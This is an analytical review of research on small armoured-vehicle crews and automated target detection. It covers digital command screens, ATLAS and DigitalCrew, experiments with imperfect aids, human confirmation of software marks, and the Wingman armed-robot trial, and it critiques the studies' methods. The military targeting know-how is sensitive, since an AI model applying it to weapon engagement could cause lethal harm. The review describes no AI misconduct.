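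Although equipped crews found targets earlier, Leibrecht and colleagues saw no reliable difference in the range at which crews hit targets, perhaps because crews still used ordinary sights to check whether a vehicle was hostile. In the counterattack, equipped battalions lost 4.4 per cent of their vehicles, while the others lost 9.4 per cent. But there was no significant difference in losses across all three battles, and the researchers tested the counterattack by itself only after finding this.

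All of these commanders led units, and using the map screen did not stop their crews from fighting. In the first battle, the crews of company commanders and deputies fired about 15 rounds each with either set of equipment. In the counterattack they fired about eight. This suggests that a commander with a gunner and a driver can lead a unit from a screen while the crew keeps fighting. It does not show how the lack of a loader affected the crews, because no crew had one. Leibrecht and colleagues note only that the crews had less capacity to search without a loader.

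After the last battle, the researchers asked commanders questions such as how many tanks each side had lost and how far their unit had moved, and combined the answers into an awareness score out of 100. Battalion leaders scored 33 with the new equipment and 31 without it. Company leaders scored 22 with it and 24 without it. Neither difference was significant, although commanders with the equipment said they had a better picture of the battle. A single memory test at the end may have missed a benefit during the fighting.

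The commanders with conventional equipment were significantly more confident in their estimates of enemy tanks destroyed and of their own losses, but their estimates were no more accurate. Measuring awareness by asking commanders how well they understood the battle would have wrongly favoured this group on those questions.

In *Training and Soldier-Machine Interface for the Combat Vehicle Command and Control System*, Atwood, Winsch and colleagues (1994) report where commanders looked, based on research assistants' estimates of how they divided their attention. These are the averages for company commanders and deputies in the first battle.

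| Device | With digital equipment | Conventional equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Map and report screen | 60% | Not fitted |
| Independent thermal viewer | 32% | Not fitted |
| Vision blocks | 5% | 88% |
| Extension of the gunner's sight | 3% | 12% |

Across all the battles and both levels of command, commanders gave the vision blocks 5 per cent of their attention with the new equipment and 82 per cent without it. The text of the report gives lower averages for the two screens, 34 and 14 per cent, but only the tabulated figures add up to 100. Commanders with the new equipment still had vision blocks, but the screens drew their attention away, and trainers saw some commanders fixate on the thermal viewer and ignore everything else.

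The simulator probably exaggerated this shift. Its hatches did not open, and its vision blocks showed the commander a crude picture of only 60 degrees of the battlefield instead of the full circle. Real vision blocks would have given commanders more reason to look up. Still, the figures suggest that a crew can lose much of its direct view because a screen is more useful or demands more attention, even if no one closes a hatch or removes a window.

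The screen also reduced voice traffic on the battalion's radio networks, from 53.5 minutes to 25.6 in the first battle. But commanders complained of too many written reports, many of them duplicates, and company leaders received the heavier load. In a two-person crew, digital messages might therefore give the commander less to listen to but more to read.

### Automating the loader's work

Minkov and colleagues' other remedy was more automation. Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) state in the abstract of *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* that operators' awareness is lower at high levels of automation, which at first seems to count against this remedy. In their Chinese experiment, thirty men aged 20 to 35 drove a simulated armoured vehicle through plains and woods in sessions of about 15 minutes, and fired at enemy vehicles. The researchers measured the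 men's awareness with SAGAT and SART.

The measured results do not support the abstract.

| Measure | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT score | 73.25 | 83.33 |
| SART score | 19.225 | 19.2 |
| Correct operations | 94.4% | 87.33% |
| Shots on target | 85.4% | 87.33% |
| Time to destroy a target | 18.51 s | 31.82 s |

With more automation, the SAGAT score was higher and the SART score was almost unchanged. Crews took 13 seconds longer to destroy a target, which would mean lower awareness by the researchers' own reasoning, but they report that the differences between the two levels of automation were not significant. Yet they conclude that awareness rises with automation, the opposite of the claim in the abstract.

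The evidence for lower awareness comes mainly from eye measurements. With more automation, the men's eyelids opened 1.4 millimetres less and their pupils were slightly narrower, which Pei and colleagues interpret as a sign of declining attention. But eyelids also opened less in men who received both sound and map cues, and there the researchers interpreted it as a sign of better awareness. The same measurement cannot support both interpretations without some further reason to distinguish the two cases.

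The data also have problems. The blink rates are all close to 60 per second, which is impossible for a human. The results for low automation are almost identical to those for map cues alone, so the two comparisons probably reuse one set of sessions. The significance tests Pei and colleagues publish, for experience and the frequency of instrument warnings, fit about six observations instead of 30 people. The abstract also ranks sound and map cues together above either alone, although the men scored highest on SAGAT with sound alone.

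The higher level of automation covered only steps such as selecting and loading ammunition, and the operator still had to find every target. Even clean results would therefore reveal little about software that searches for targets on the crew's behalf. The experiment does not establish whether automation makes a small crew less alert or whether it is safe.

### Warnings, awareness and trust

A crew of two can look at a map only if it trusts something else to watch the road or the horizon. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) studied this trade-off between watching and doing another task, using a civilian driving simulator and US Army funding. Thirty people sat in a car that steered itself along a highway but could not get around a stopped vehicle in its lane. During the drive, they searched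 for the letter Q among Os on a touchscreen to earn points and the chance of a cash bonus.

Each person drove three times for about ten minutes. On one drive the car gave no messages. On another, a voice announced "Stopped vehicle ahead". On the third, the voice also said either that the driver didn't need to act or that the driver should take control. Drivers lost 15 points for coming too close to a stopped vehicle and 25 for a collision or emergency stop, which gave them a reason not to trust the car blindly.

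| Measure | No message | Warning | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Overall SART awareness | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Time spent looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Time before taking control | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |

Petersen and colleagues conclude that supporting awareness raises trust. The simple warning raised trust significantly but did not raise measured awareness. Adding the instruction raised awareness but produced no significant further gain in trust. The messages may therefore have increased trust directly, by showing drivers that the car had noticed the obstacle. The published awareness scores also appear to omit a step of the SART formula. For the first two drives, they equal understanding plus the supply of attention, without subtracting the demand on attention. Correcting this would not change the order of those two drives.

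Drivers' behaviour only partly matched the trust they reported. They looked at the road less on both drives with messages, as trusting drivers would. But they did not take control reliably later with the full instruction than with no message. They took over earliest with the simple warning, often before it played, because it came about nine seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared.

The most relevant result for a small armoured crew is that people who received warnings spent about a third less time watching the road. This freed them for other work and did no harm, because the warnings covered every stopped vehicle and were always correct. An enemy hides and is not confined to a lane, so a crew that reduced its own search as much would depend on the software for whatever it no longer watched.

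### Carmel

Israel has pursued the two-person crew since Minkov and colleagues' experiments, mainly by adding automation. Israel Defense's *Unveiled at Latrun Week* describes an early simulation of the country's Carmel programme with the same layout as the Future Combat Vehicle. Two people sat side by side, each could do every task, and they fought mainly in towns with the hatches closed.

In 2019, Janes reported that the programme aimed to cut crews from four to two by having the vehicle drive itself, detect threats and recommend decisions. The defence ministry wanted soldiers to make only the decisions the machine could not yet make, according to IOL's *A new Israeli tank features Xbox controllers, AI honed by 'StarCraft II'*. If this automation worked, it would remove much of the load that overwhelmed the platoon commanders in Experiment II. It would also make the crew depend on several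 pieces of software at once.

In Defense News' *Israel to enter era of closed hatch combat, see-through tanks* (2017), Boaz Cohen of the defence company Elbit Systems acknowledged that closed hatches went against Israeli crews' habit of fighting with their heads out of the hatch, and that foreign armies might also need time to accept the idea.

Elbit, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) each built a demonstrator for two soldiers. Defense Update reports that all three companies used the M113, an old tracked personnel carrier, as a stand-in for the future vehicle. Janes' *AUSA 2021* (2021) reports that the ministry chose IAI for the next phase after a live demonstration. IAI says it has "proven" the two-person concept, in a statement carried by European Security & Defence.

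That is the winner's description of its own entry. The competition compared three two-person vehicles, so it could show which was best but not what a third or fourth crew member would have added. It did go further than Minkov and colleagues' simulator, because two people operated a real vehicle with the hatches shut. The US Army also used real vehicles when it tested the Bradley with a crew of two instead of three, as a general told Breaking Defense (2020). The Army was confident enough in the idea to require a two-soldier crew in its draft specification for the Bradley's successor.

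JNS's *Israel seeks to change the face of the battlefield with AI-powered autonomous* reported that Carmel's second phase moved on to vehicles working in formation, which is closer to the situation in which two people struggled in Experiment II. Butterworth (2022) describes a planned force of only two crewed vehicles and many uncrewed ones, which adds the supervision problem that fan-out is meant to measure. Carmel set out to halve the four-person tank crew, but the vehicle for this phase has four operator stations. If the army fills all of them, the lead vehicle will carry as many people as a tank does now.

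## Experiments on automated target detection for gunners

The software in the Israeli simulators found targets more reliably than real equipment could. Detection software in a real vehicle will miss some enemies and mark some warm rocks as targets. Several experiments have measured how such errors affect its users.

### From sensor image to marked target

A thermal camera turns differences in heat into a grid of brightness values. Engineers train recognition software on many such images, in which people have labelled the vehicles and soldiers. The software then searches each new frame for similar patterns, scores them and draws a box around anything that scores above a threshold. It may add a label such as "tank", and it matches boxes from one frame to the next so that the box follows a moving object.

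The computer can also work out the object's direction and signal it with a tone, a dot on a diagram or a vibration on one side of the gunner's body. A vibration reaches a gunner who is looking elsewhere, but it is imprecise. With eight vibrators around the waist, each covers 45 degrees, more than five times the field of view of the M60A3 gunner's day sight. A box on a screen shows exactly where to look, but the gunner must be watching that screen.

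The US Army's Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System, or ATLAS, is a prototype that automates much of an engagement. A reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) tried it at Aberdeen Proving Ground. An infrared camera monitored a gunnery range, and close-up pictures of possible targets, including dummy soldiers, dummy vehicles and a real pick-up truck, appeared along the edge of a touchscreen. When the reporter released a safety and tapped a picture, an unmanned turret 20 yards away pointed its 50-millimetre gun at that target. The system also chose the ammunition, such as airbursting shells for infantry. Pressing one more button would have fired the gun, but the Army had disabled it for the visit.

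M1 crews do most of the work of finding and engaging targets by hand, from turning the sights to selecting the ammunition, as a master gunner explains in C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020). With ATLAS, a person still picks the target and fires, but the screen shows only objects that pass the software's threshold. If the software misses an enemy, no picture of it appears for the gunner to tap, so somebody must also keep searching the scene. Recognising an object's type also doesn't establish whether it is hostile, since the same pick-up truck could carry a machine gun or a family.

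An Army video, Thompson's *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)* (2020), says the system lets crews engage three targets in the time they would normally need for one. The Army's description of the video gives no measurements to support this. By October 2020, 44 soldiers had tried ATLAS, none of them with live ammunition, and the Army was mainly asking what they thought of the interface.

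Soldiers tried ATLAS on an M1 Abrams during a large exercise in California in November 2022, according to The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System*. The Army is applying the same idea to other sensors in newer projects. One of the two Army centres that developed ATLAS is working on target recognition for small drones, as Lafontaine (2025) reports in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*. The Army also plans to build aided target detection into FALCONS, a new long-range sensor for scouts. In *Soldiers Engage with Advanced Battlefield Sensor Prototypes*, Bortot (2026) describes 13 soldiers commenting on the handgrips, buttons and screen layouts of early designs in February 2026. The event produced no evidence about how well the software detects targets.

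FALCONS will use the Army's third-generation thermal cameras. The Army is also investing $150 million in cooling systems for such cameras on the XM30 and the M1E3, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Commits $150M to 3GEN FLIR Thermal Imaging*. A sharper picture should reduce both false alarms and misses.

The defence company Thales set out in 2020 to build software, called DigitalCrew, that would give crews similar help. In Calibre Defence's *From man to machine*, Thales says it wanted the software to perform tasks such as keeping an aiming mark on a drone or alerting the crew to a suspicious object at long range. DigitalCrew can also turn a sight towards a target of interest, according to Shephard Media's *Thales looks to boost DigitalCrew system through AI and human-machine teaming trials*. Barton (2025) reports in *IAV 2025* that Thales was fitting DigitalCrew to German Boxer armoured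 vehicles by January 2025.

A year later, Thales was adding a function that ranks threats, with help from the British Army's armoured trials unit. Rozouvan (2026), in *IAV 2026*, quotes the company's Stewart MacPherson as saying that an image full of boxes would overwhelm crews. MacPherson also said it was hard to tell how much the software reduces crews' mental burden, and the company now wants to measure this. Ranking would shorten the list of marks, but it could introduce a new kind of error, in which the software correctly detects a missile team but ranks it below a truck.

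### A gunner who also runs a robot

In the early 2000s the US Army was planning a tank whose crew of three would also control a robotic vehicle, without a dedicated operator. A workload model suggested giving this task to the gunner, who was overloaded least often. In some runs, however, the modelled gunner stopped searching for targets in order to deal with the robot.

Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, tested the combined job for the Army Research Laboratory with 24 university students. Each student took three simulated rides of about 15 minutes along a 4.3-kilometre route with ten hostile targets and ten civilians. The student turned a sensor with a joystick, fired at the hostile targets and called out the civilians. A red dot beside a diagram of the vehicle and a vibration at the waist both showed the direction of possible hostile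 targets, but never cued civilians.

The robot task changed from ride to ride. In the easiest version, the robot drove itself while the student watched its video and called out targets. In another, the robot also drove itself, but the student examined still pictures from it, marked targets on a map and sent reports. In the hardest, the student drove the robot with a joystick and also marked and reported targets. Throughout each ride, the student heard a recorded reasoning or memory question every 33 seconds.

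For half the students, the aid cued all ten hostile targets but also gave eight false alarms. For the others, it gave no false alarms but cued only two of the ten targets. Chen and Terrence describe both aids as 60 per cent reliable, since each was right on 12 of 20 occasions. The two must have seemed very different to the students, because the first gave an alert every 50 seconds on average, nearly half of them false, while the second gave only two in a whole ride, both correct.

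| Task and type of aid | Watching the robot's video | Reviewing its pictures | Driving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile targets found, false-alarm-prone | 77.5% | 55.1% | 64.4% |
| Hostile targets found, miss-prone | 60.8% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Civilians found, false-alarm-prone | 32.5% | 44.2% | 31.9% |
| Civilians found, miss-prone | 58.3% | 46.7% | 41.3% |
| Robot's targets found, false-alarm-prone | 90.8% | 63.9% | 77.0% |
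| Robot's targets found, miss-prone | 90.6% | 74.2% | 63.7% |
| Questions answered correctly, false-alarm-prone | 80.2% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| Questions answered correctly, miss-prone | 87.0% | 81.2% | 80.5% |

Students found significantly more hostile targets when they only had to watch the robot's video than when they had to review its pictures or drive it. The effect of the aid is less clear. Averaged over the three rides, students with the false-alarm-prone aid found 66 per cent of the hostile targets and 36 per cent of the civilians. Those with the miss-prone aid found 55 per cent of the hostile targets and 49 per cent of the civilians. Chen and Terrence do not report either difference as significant.

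Students who drove the robot found more of its targets with the false-alarm-prone aid, while those who reviewed its pictures found more with the miss-prone one. The driving result fits the theory that a miss-prone aid harms other tasks because the gunner has to keep checking for targets the aid may have missed. The picture-reviewing result contradicts that theory.

No group worked without an aid, so the experiment did not test whether either aid was better than none. Chen and Terrence cite a review by Wickens and Dixon, which estimated that an aid less than about 70 per cent reliable is worse than no aid. Both aids were below that level. But they behaved very differently despite being equally reliable, so a single percentage is only a crude guide to whether an aid helps.

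### Differences in attention control

Before the rides, the students rated how well they could concentrate and switch between tasks. Chen and Terrence used these ratings to divide them into a lower and a higher group. The next table shows the average share of hostile targets each group found.

| Attention control | Type of aid | Students | Watching video | Reviewing pictures | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
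| Lower | False-alarm-prone | 5 | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Lower | Miss-prone | 7 | 60% | 49% | 40% |
| Higher | False-alarm-prone | 7 | 74% | 47% | 59% |
| Higher | Miss-prone | 5 | 62% | 60% | 64% |

The lower group found 73 per cent of the targets overall with the false-alarm-prone aid and 50 per cent with the miss-prone one. They apparently followed the cues, which worked well when the aid cued every target and badly when it cued two in ten. With the miss-prone aid, they also found fewer targets as the robot task became more demanding, though the groups were too small for this trend to be statistically significant. The higher group found about 60 per cent with the miss-prone aid however demanding the robot task was, so they must have been searching for themselves.

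Chen and Terrence conclude that misses do more harm than false alarms to people with low attention control, and that the reverse is true for people with high attention control. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Students with high attention control averaged nearly the same with both aids, 60 per cent with the false-alarm-prone one and 62 per cent with the miss-prone one. The statistical analysis also split the students by spatial ability, which left two of its eight groups with only one person each. If every group counts equally, the averages become 53 and 70 per cent, but much of that gap comes from a single student who did very well.

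The same pattern appeared in the robot task and in the search for civilians. The report describes the civilian result as significant, although the test statistic it gives falls short of the usual threshold.

Both groups rated their trust in the aid similarly, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the difference in how they used it. Groups of five to seven students are too small to justify choosing a gunner's alarm settings from a personality test. But the results are another reason for an army testing an aid to examine how gunners differ, as well as their average performance, because those who follow the aid most closely may suffer most when it misses a target.

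Students with high spatial ability found more hostile targets and tended to favour the vibration cues, while those with lower spatial ability tended to favour the red dot, even though they had to look away from the scene to see it.

### Cues that draw attention away from other targets

A perfectly reliable aid can still cause people to miss things it does not mark. In an earlier experiment in the same series, accurate cues helped students find hostile targets, but the students noticed fewer of the uncued civilians.

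Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested eight military participants and eight civilians. Each sat in a room with pictures of hilly terrain projected on the walls and wore glasses that imitated a helmet display. In every trial they searched for a tank, a soldier or a land mine. In one trial in ten, the scene also included a nuclear device, which they had been told to prioritise over everything else.

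An arrow always pointed towards each tank and became a lock-on mark when the tank came into view. Mines had an arrow half the time, and soldiers and the nuclear device never had one. The nuclear device, however, always appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier and stood out more from the background than they did.

Participants found mines much faster with the arrow, with no measurable loss of accuracy. But they reported the nuclear device in 72 per cent of trials when it was near an uncued soldier, and in only 53 per cent when it was near a cued tank. The cue apparently drew their attention to the tank and away from the more important device beside it.

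This comparison probably exaggerates how much a cue narrows attention. Each trial ended when the participant reported one object, so anyone who reported the tank first had no chance to find the device afterwards, whereas a gunner can keep looking. The cued objects were also all tanks and the uncued ones all soldiers, so differences in their appearance may have contributed to the result. Still, a crew that has just destroyed the target in the box may assume that the software found everything, stop searching too soon and overlook a missile team nearby.

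Participants found almost every tank and soldier in the ordinary trials, but they failed to report the nuclear device in more than a quarter of trials even when it appeared near an uncued soldier. They were probably less alert to it because it seldom appeared. An aid could help with rare threats, but only if its designers have trained it to recognise them.

Participants told friend from foe more accurately when the lock-on mark stayed in a fixed place, showing only that a tank was somewhere in view, than when it lay directly over the tank. Yeh and colleagues had warned that a mark over an object can hide the details needed to identify it. That may be only part of the reason, because the result also includes soldiers, who had no mark. However, when the nuclear device was near a soldier, participants found it more often with the display that placed marks over objects. Gunners may therefore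 want a mark over the target while they search and a way to remove it before they identify the target.

### Telling people how reliable an aid is

Combat identification aids have a narrower purpose than target-finding software, which is to help identify friendly targets. One common type sends a coded signal to a vehicle or soldier, and a friendly unit with a working transponder answers automatically. If there is no answer, the aid reports "unknown". The target could then be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed, so how far to rely on "unknown" depends on how often targets labelled this way turn out to be enemies.

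In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) varied the system's reliability in a simulated task with 24 people and told half of them how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to treat targets as hostile more appropriately when the reliability changed. The others had to estimate it from experience, which is difficult when feedback is rare.

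Explaining why an aid makes mistakes can affect trust differently from stating how often it makes them. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to decide whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an imperfect aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, the students distrusted it even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained why it might err, the students trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. A gunner who is told that software confuses warm rocks with engines could therefore trust it too much, unless the gunner also learns how often this happens.

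A reliability figure is useful only in conditions like those where it was measured. As the base-rate example showed, a figure from a range full of enemies would be far too high for a patrol that meets few. Armies could instead give crews separate reliability figures for when the system marks a target and when it marks nothing, in several kinds of terrain, along with the number of enemies to expect.

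### What happens when operators confirm each mark

The common remedy for unreliable software is to have a person confirm each target before anyone shoots. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) recorded how often 36 active-duty military personnel, trained to find threats on the sea floor, accepted correct and incorrect marks made by software. They searched sonar images for three types of object, one of which was the main target. The software drew dashed circles around possible main targets, and the operators clicked "Accept" or "Reject" for each.

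The researchers designed the software to imitate the performance of systems in service. The operators knew what kind of object it was meant to mark but, because the performance of those systems is secret, they did not know how often it was right.

Rested operators accepted only 27 per cent of the software's incorrect marks that they saw, but they also rejected 22 per cent of the correct ones. The software did not improve the search overall. Operators found 79 per cent of the main targets with or without it. They took an average of 103 minutes with the marks and 89 without, though the evidence for a real difference in time was weak.

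Each operator stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four sessions, the last at seven in the morning. In that session they still found 78 per cent of the main targets and accepted incorrect marks about as often as before. But their average trust in the software fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, and they became more confident in their own false alarms. A tired gunner might likewise detect targets as well as ever but be less able to tell the commander which detections are reliable.

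The software may not be why performance held steady. No one searched without it when tired, and in an earlier study by the same group, operators who searched without any marks also kept up their performance through the night. Smith and colleagues think the operators' expertise is the more likely reason.

The sonar task resembles a gunner's in that trained people searched cluttered images for uncommon targets, helped by software that missed some targets and marked some things that were not targets. But they worked on recorded images at their own speed, for up to three hours, and could go back and change an answer. They had no vehicle to control, no radio to answer and no enemy about to fire. A gunner with a few seconds to decide would probably judge the software's marks less accurately, so the sonar results may be closer to the best that human confirmation can achieve than to what happens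 in a moving tank.

In the patrol example, 18 of the 67 marks were real targets. A gunner who accepted 80 per cent of correct marks and 25 per cent of incorrect ones would approve about 14 enemies and 12 harmless objects. Confirmation would double the share of real targets from 27 to 54 per cent, but nearly half of the approved targets would still be harmless.

### When confirmation is an independent check

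Two checks work best together when they fail on different objects. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software marks 50 of 1,000 harmless objects as targets and that a gunner working alone would mistake 4 per cent of harmless objects for enemies. If the gunner is no more likely to be wrong about the marked objects than about others, two of the 50 will pass both checks. But if the software marks rocks that also look like tanks to the gunner, and the gunner accepts a quarter of the marked objects, 12 or 13 will pass, about six times as many as an army would expect if it assumed the errors were unrelated.

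People and software can make the same error because they use the same picture. The ATLAS close-ups come from the infrared camera whose images the software has already searched. If a civilian truck and an enemy truck give off the same pattern of heat, a gunner cannot tell them apart by looking at that pattern again. The gunner can get new evidence by switching to a daylight camera, raising the magnification or checking the positions of friendly units. A commander can also get new evidence by looking directly at the target through an open hatch or a vision block.

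The mark can also influence the person. A gunner who sees a box labelled "tank" may look for features that fit the label and stop once he or she has found enough of them. The sonar experiment showed no clear sign of this. The operators' overall false alarm rate was about 80 per cent both with and without the marks, on an unusual measure that leaves out most of the empty sea floor. This suggests that most of the objects they wrongly accepted would have fooled them without the marks. Their errors may therefore have overlapped with the software's because the images were ambiguous. If so, giving people a second sensor would help more than training them to be more sceptical.

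Researchers could test whether the software's boxes or the thermal image itself leads gunners to mistake warm rocks for tanks by showing them the same rocks with and without boxes. If gunners called more rocks tanks when the boxes were present, the boxes would be influencing their judgment. If the number was the same in both conditions but higher than for ordinary rocks, the cause would be the image. One crew member could judge the object before seeing the software's label to reduce the box's influence, though this would take longer.

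Lack of time is the main obstacle to careful checking. If a crew normally takes 12 seconds per target, the Army's claim for ATLAS implies 4 seconds, including the decision to fire. A five-second look through the daylight sight would take longer than that. Under such pressure, the human check can become a formality. Human supervision did not prevent Patriot missile batteries from shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003.

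Confirmation also doesn't help with enemies the software misses, because it never marks them for approval. Students with lower attention control who drove the robot with the miss-prone aid found only 40 per cent of the hostile targets, and having to confirm every mark would not have raised that figure. Someone still has to search the unmarked parts of the scene, which uses some of the time the software was meant to save.

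### How often targets appear

Targets in laboratory experiments appear far more often than real ones usually do. The students in Chen and Terrence's experiment encountered a hostile target every 90 seconds on average, and every trial in Yeh and colleagues' experiment contained a target. Targets were rarer in the sonar images, with ten objects of the three types in a session of about an hour and a half, but real sonar operators may search an entire set of images and find nothing.

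The difference matters because false alarms continue when there are no enemies. Chen and Terrence's false-alarm-prone aid gave eight false alarms in 15 minutes, which would be 256 in an eight-hour watch. If two enemies appeared in that time, fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real, compared with more than half in the experiment. Gunners would probably start ignoring such an aid much sooner than the students did, or switch it off.

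On the same watch, a crew might put too much trust in an aid that tends to miss targets. It would give no alerts for hours, nearly always correctly, so the crew would have little reason to keep searching. If it then missed an enemy, they might not find out until the enemy fired.

Experimenters use frequent targets because realistic rates would make their studies much longer. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent in the share of targets found, they need roughly 80 targets for each version of an aid. Chen and Terrence's scenario provides that many in eight 15-minute rides, whereas a study with two enemies per eight-hour watch would need about 40 watches for each version.

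## Soldiers supervising robotic vehicles: field trials and surveys

The students in Chen and Terrence's experiment drove a simulated robot. In October 2018, the US Army gave soldiers and marines a similar job with a real robot and, on some runs, live ammunition. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes the week of trials at Fort Benning, Georgia.

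### Two crews and one armed robot

The Wingman programme used two HMMWVs, the type of truck that the Army had driven around its barrel course in 2001. One carried a crew, while the other was unmanned and had a gun on a remotely operated mount.

Five people worked from the crewed truck: a driver, a vehicle commander, the operator of a long-range scouting sensor, a robot operator and a robot gunner. An engineer from the project drove for both crews, so the other four in each crew were troops. The four Marines taught machine-gun tactics and had all deployed on combat operations. The four Soldiers were cavalry scouts who had already passed the kind of gunnery test used in the exercise.

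To engage a target, the sensor operator measured its distance with a laser, which placed a symbol on the other crew members' maps. The robot operator then moved the robot to where its gun could reach the target, and the gunner aimed the gun using its camera picture. If the commander decided to fire, the gunner pulled the trigger.

The commander, gunner and robot operator each had a touchscreen with a map, live video and pop-up warnings. They liked being able to look over the screens and through the windscreen to see the ground around their own truck directly. They depended mostly on video to see the robot's surroundings. The gun's own sight had no daylight camera to help the gunner tell whose vehicle was in view.

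Engineers designed the robot to drive itself between points on a map, and in the exercise its operator could use this mode or drive it with a gamepad. The weapon software could detect possible targets, follow the one the gunner chose and keep the gun on it. It could also turn the gun automatically towards a target that the sensor operator had marked. On the real vehicle, though, this automatic turning had trouble with elevation and was inaccurate, so the crews controlled the gun entirely manually. The exercise therefore tested remote control of a gun more than supervision of an automated one.

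Each run had seven engagements worth 100 points each, and the targets in an engagement appeared for 50 seconds. On dry runs the crews carried out the engagements without ammunition. On live runs an Army safety rule forbade firing on the move, so the robot stood still with chocks under its wheels. The table gives each crew's score out of 700, with the number of engagements it passed in brackets.

| Date in October | Type of run | Soldiers | Marines |
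|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Dry | 519 (4) | 477 (3) |
| 23 | Live | 306 (3) | 178 (2) |
| 24 | Blank ammunition | 655 (7) | 543 (5) |
| 24 | Dry | 672 (7) | 516 (4) |
| 24 | Dry | 683 (7) | 601 (6) |
| 25 | Dry | 677 (7) | 579 (6) |
| 25 | Live | 563 (4) | 327 (2) |

Both crews improved, but both did much worse with live ammunition. In runs without it, the commander judged when a target counted as hit, so a badly aligned gun did not lower the crew's score. On its first live run, each crew failed to fire in three of the seven engagements. The engineers scored only 556 in their own live-fire demonstration, which suggests that the equipment limited the crews' scores more than their lack of practice did.

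Schaefer and colleagues list 32 problems from recordings of the runs, of which 24 were technical errors. Video froze or blurred, the gun failed to fire, and the laser gave wrong distances. On one live run the gun fired too high and the crew had to cease fire. On another it kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch. Most of the other problems were mistakes in teamwork or in using the controls. A Marine commander had the robot parked where its gun could not turn far enough to the left. A robot operator reversed with the controls at their most sensitive setting and nearly hit a safety vehicle.

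One problem arose because the engineers did not know that the crews disarmed the gun after every target, as is standard practice. If a gunner then squeezed the grip to move the disarmed gun, the mount went into a surveillance mode that raised the barrel but left the camera where it was, so switching between armed and disarmed made the picture jump. The mount was working as designed, but to a gunner the weapon seemed to move by itself. The engineers turned the mode off.

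### What the crews asked for

Crew members said that they felt unsafe with the weapon and that losing the connection to the robot had damaged their trust in it. Yet both crews asked for more automation. They had found the automatic gun turning in the simulator extremely helpful and wanted it on the real vehicle. Their request shows that they would accept this automation if it worked, but they had not experienced the real vehicle's elevation fault and might not have trusted the version on the truck.

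The crews wanted more information. Nobody reported being overloaded, and the robot operators often had too little to do. Gunners asked for a second, wide-angle camera so that they could search between engagements. The sensor operators had no touchscreen and sometimes had to get back into the truck to ask what was going on, so the crews suggested giving them a small touchscreen. They also wanted the sensor operator to be able to label a target as friendly or hostile, because the commander had to go through several menus to do it. Finally, they asked for backup systems and for gun controls that another crew member could take over if the gunner was hit.

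A trial with two crews can reveal a fault such as the jumping gun, but it is too small to estimate how well such teams fight. No crew ran the same course with a gunner aboard the armed truck, so the scores do not show how much the distance between gunner and gun reduced performance. The Soldiers may have outscored the Marines because they knew the test, worked better together or had less equipment break during their runs. Repeating one course also lets a crew learn where the targets appear. Two of the eight participants asked for more varied training, partly because practising a single scenario can make a crew overconfident.

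### How many people each robot takes

After Wingman, the Army planned purpose-built Robotic Combat Vehicles that would drive ahead of the soldiers and meet the enemy first. The reasoning was that "we should never again trade blood for first contact" (quoted in Judson, 2023, *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans*).

*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Huang, Cooke and colleagues, 2020) uses a concept in which seven people ride in one vehicle and control it and two robots. Two people operate each of the three vehicles, and the seventh is in command. The Army also planned a simulator study for January 2021 with only three soldiers, one to operate the control vehicle and two to drive a robot each (Sterenfeld, 2021, *Army to test Robotic Combat Vehicle control system*).

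| Arrangement | People | Vehicles, including robots | People per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 Abrams | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Wingman | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Seven-person concept | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Simulator study planned for 2021 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last row describes a study of driving, so it is weak evidence of how many people a robot needs in combat. Each robot occupied two people in Wingman and the seven-person concept, whereas the fan-out formula describes a single operator with several machines. The seven-person concept still needs fewer people per vehicle than a tank does, but it puts all seven in one hull, where a single hit could stop three vehicles.

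It also stretches the platoon leader, who would oversee 14 people and six vehicles. In an interview, an officer told Huang and colleagues that, as a rule of thumb, a commander should directly manage no more than four people. The leader would therefore have to speak to one person per vehicle and rely on the others to listen in.

### When the link or the software fails

The 2021 study was meant to determine whether remote drivers should watch the robot's video on a helmet display or on a screen fixed in the vehicle. The Army planned to seat soldiers from the 4th Infantry Division in a metal box on a moving platform and show them video supplied by software. Motion matters because a remote driver feels one vehicle move while watching the view from another. Huang and colleagues warn that this conflict may make drivers sick and cause navigation errors. The sickness could be worse than the display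 sickness in earlier experiments, where drivers sat in the vehicle they were steering.

The Army had also taken stand-ins for the robots into the field in August and November 2020 to see how soldiers might work with them. Wingman shows in more detail what can go wrong. The Marines lost contact with the robot on two of their dry runs. Points the robot operator placed on the map ended up somewhere else, and drawing a route with a finger was difficult while the crewed truck was moving. On one run, a robot operator struggled to keep the robot on its path with the gamepad.

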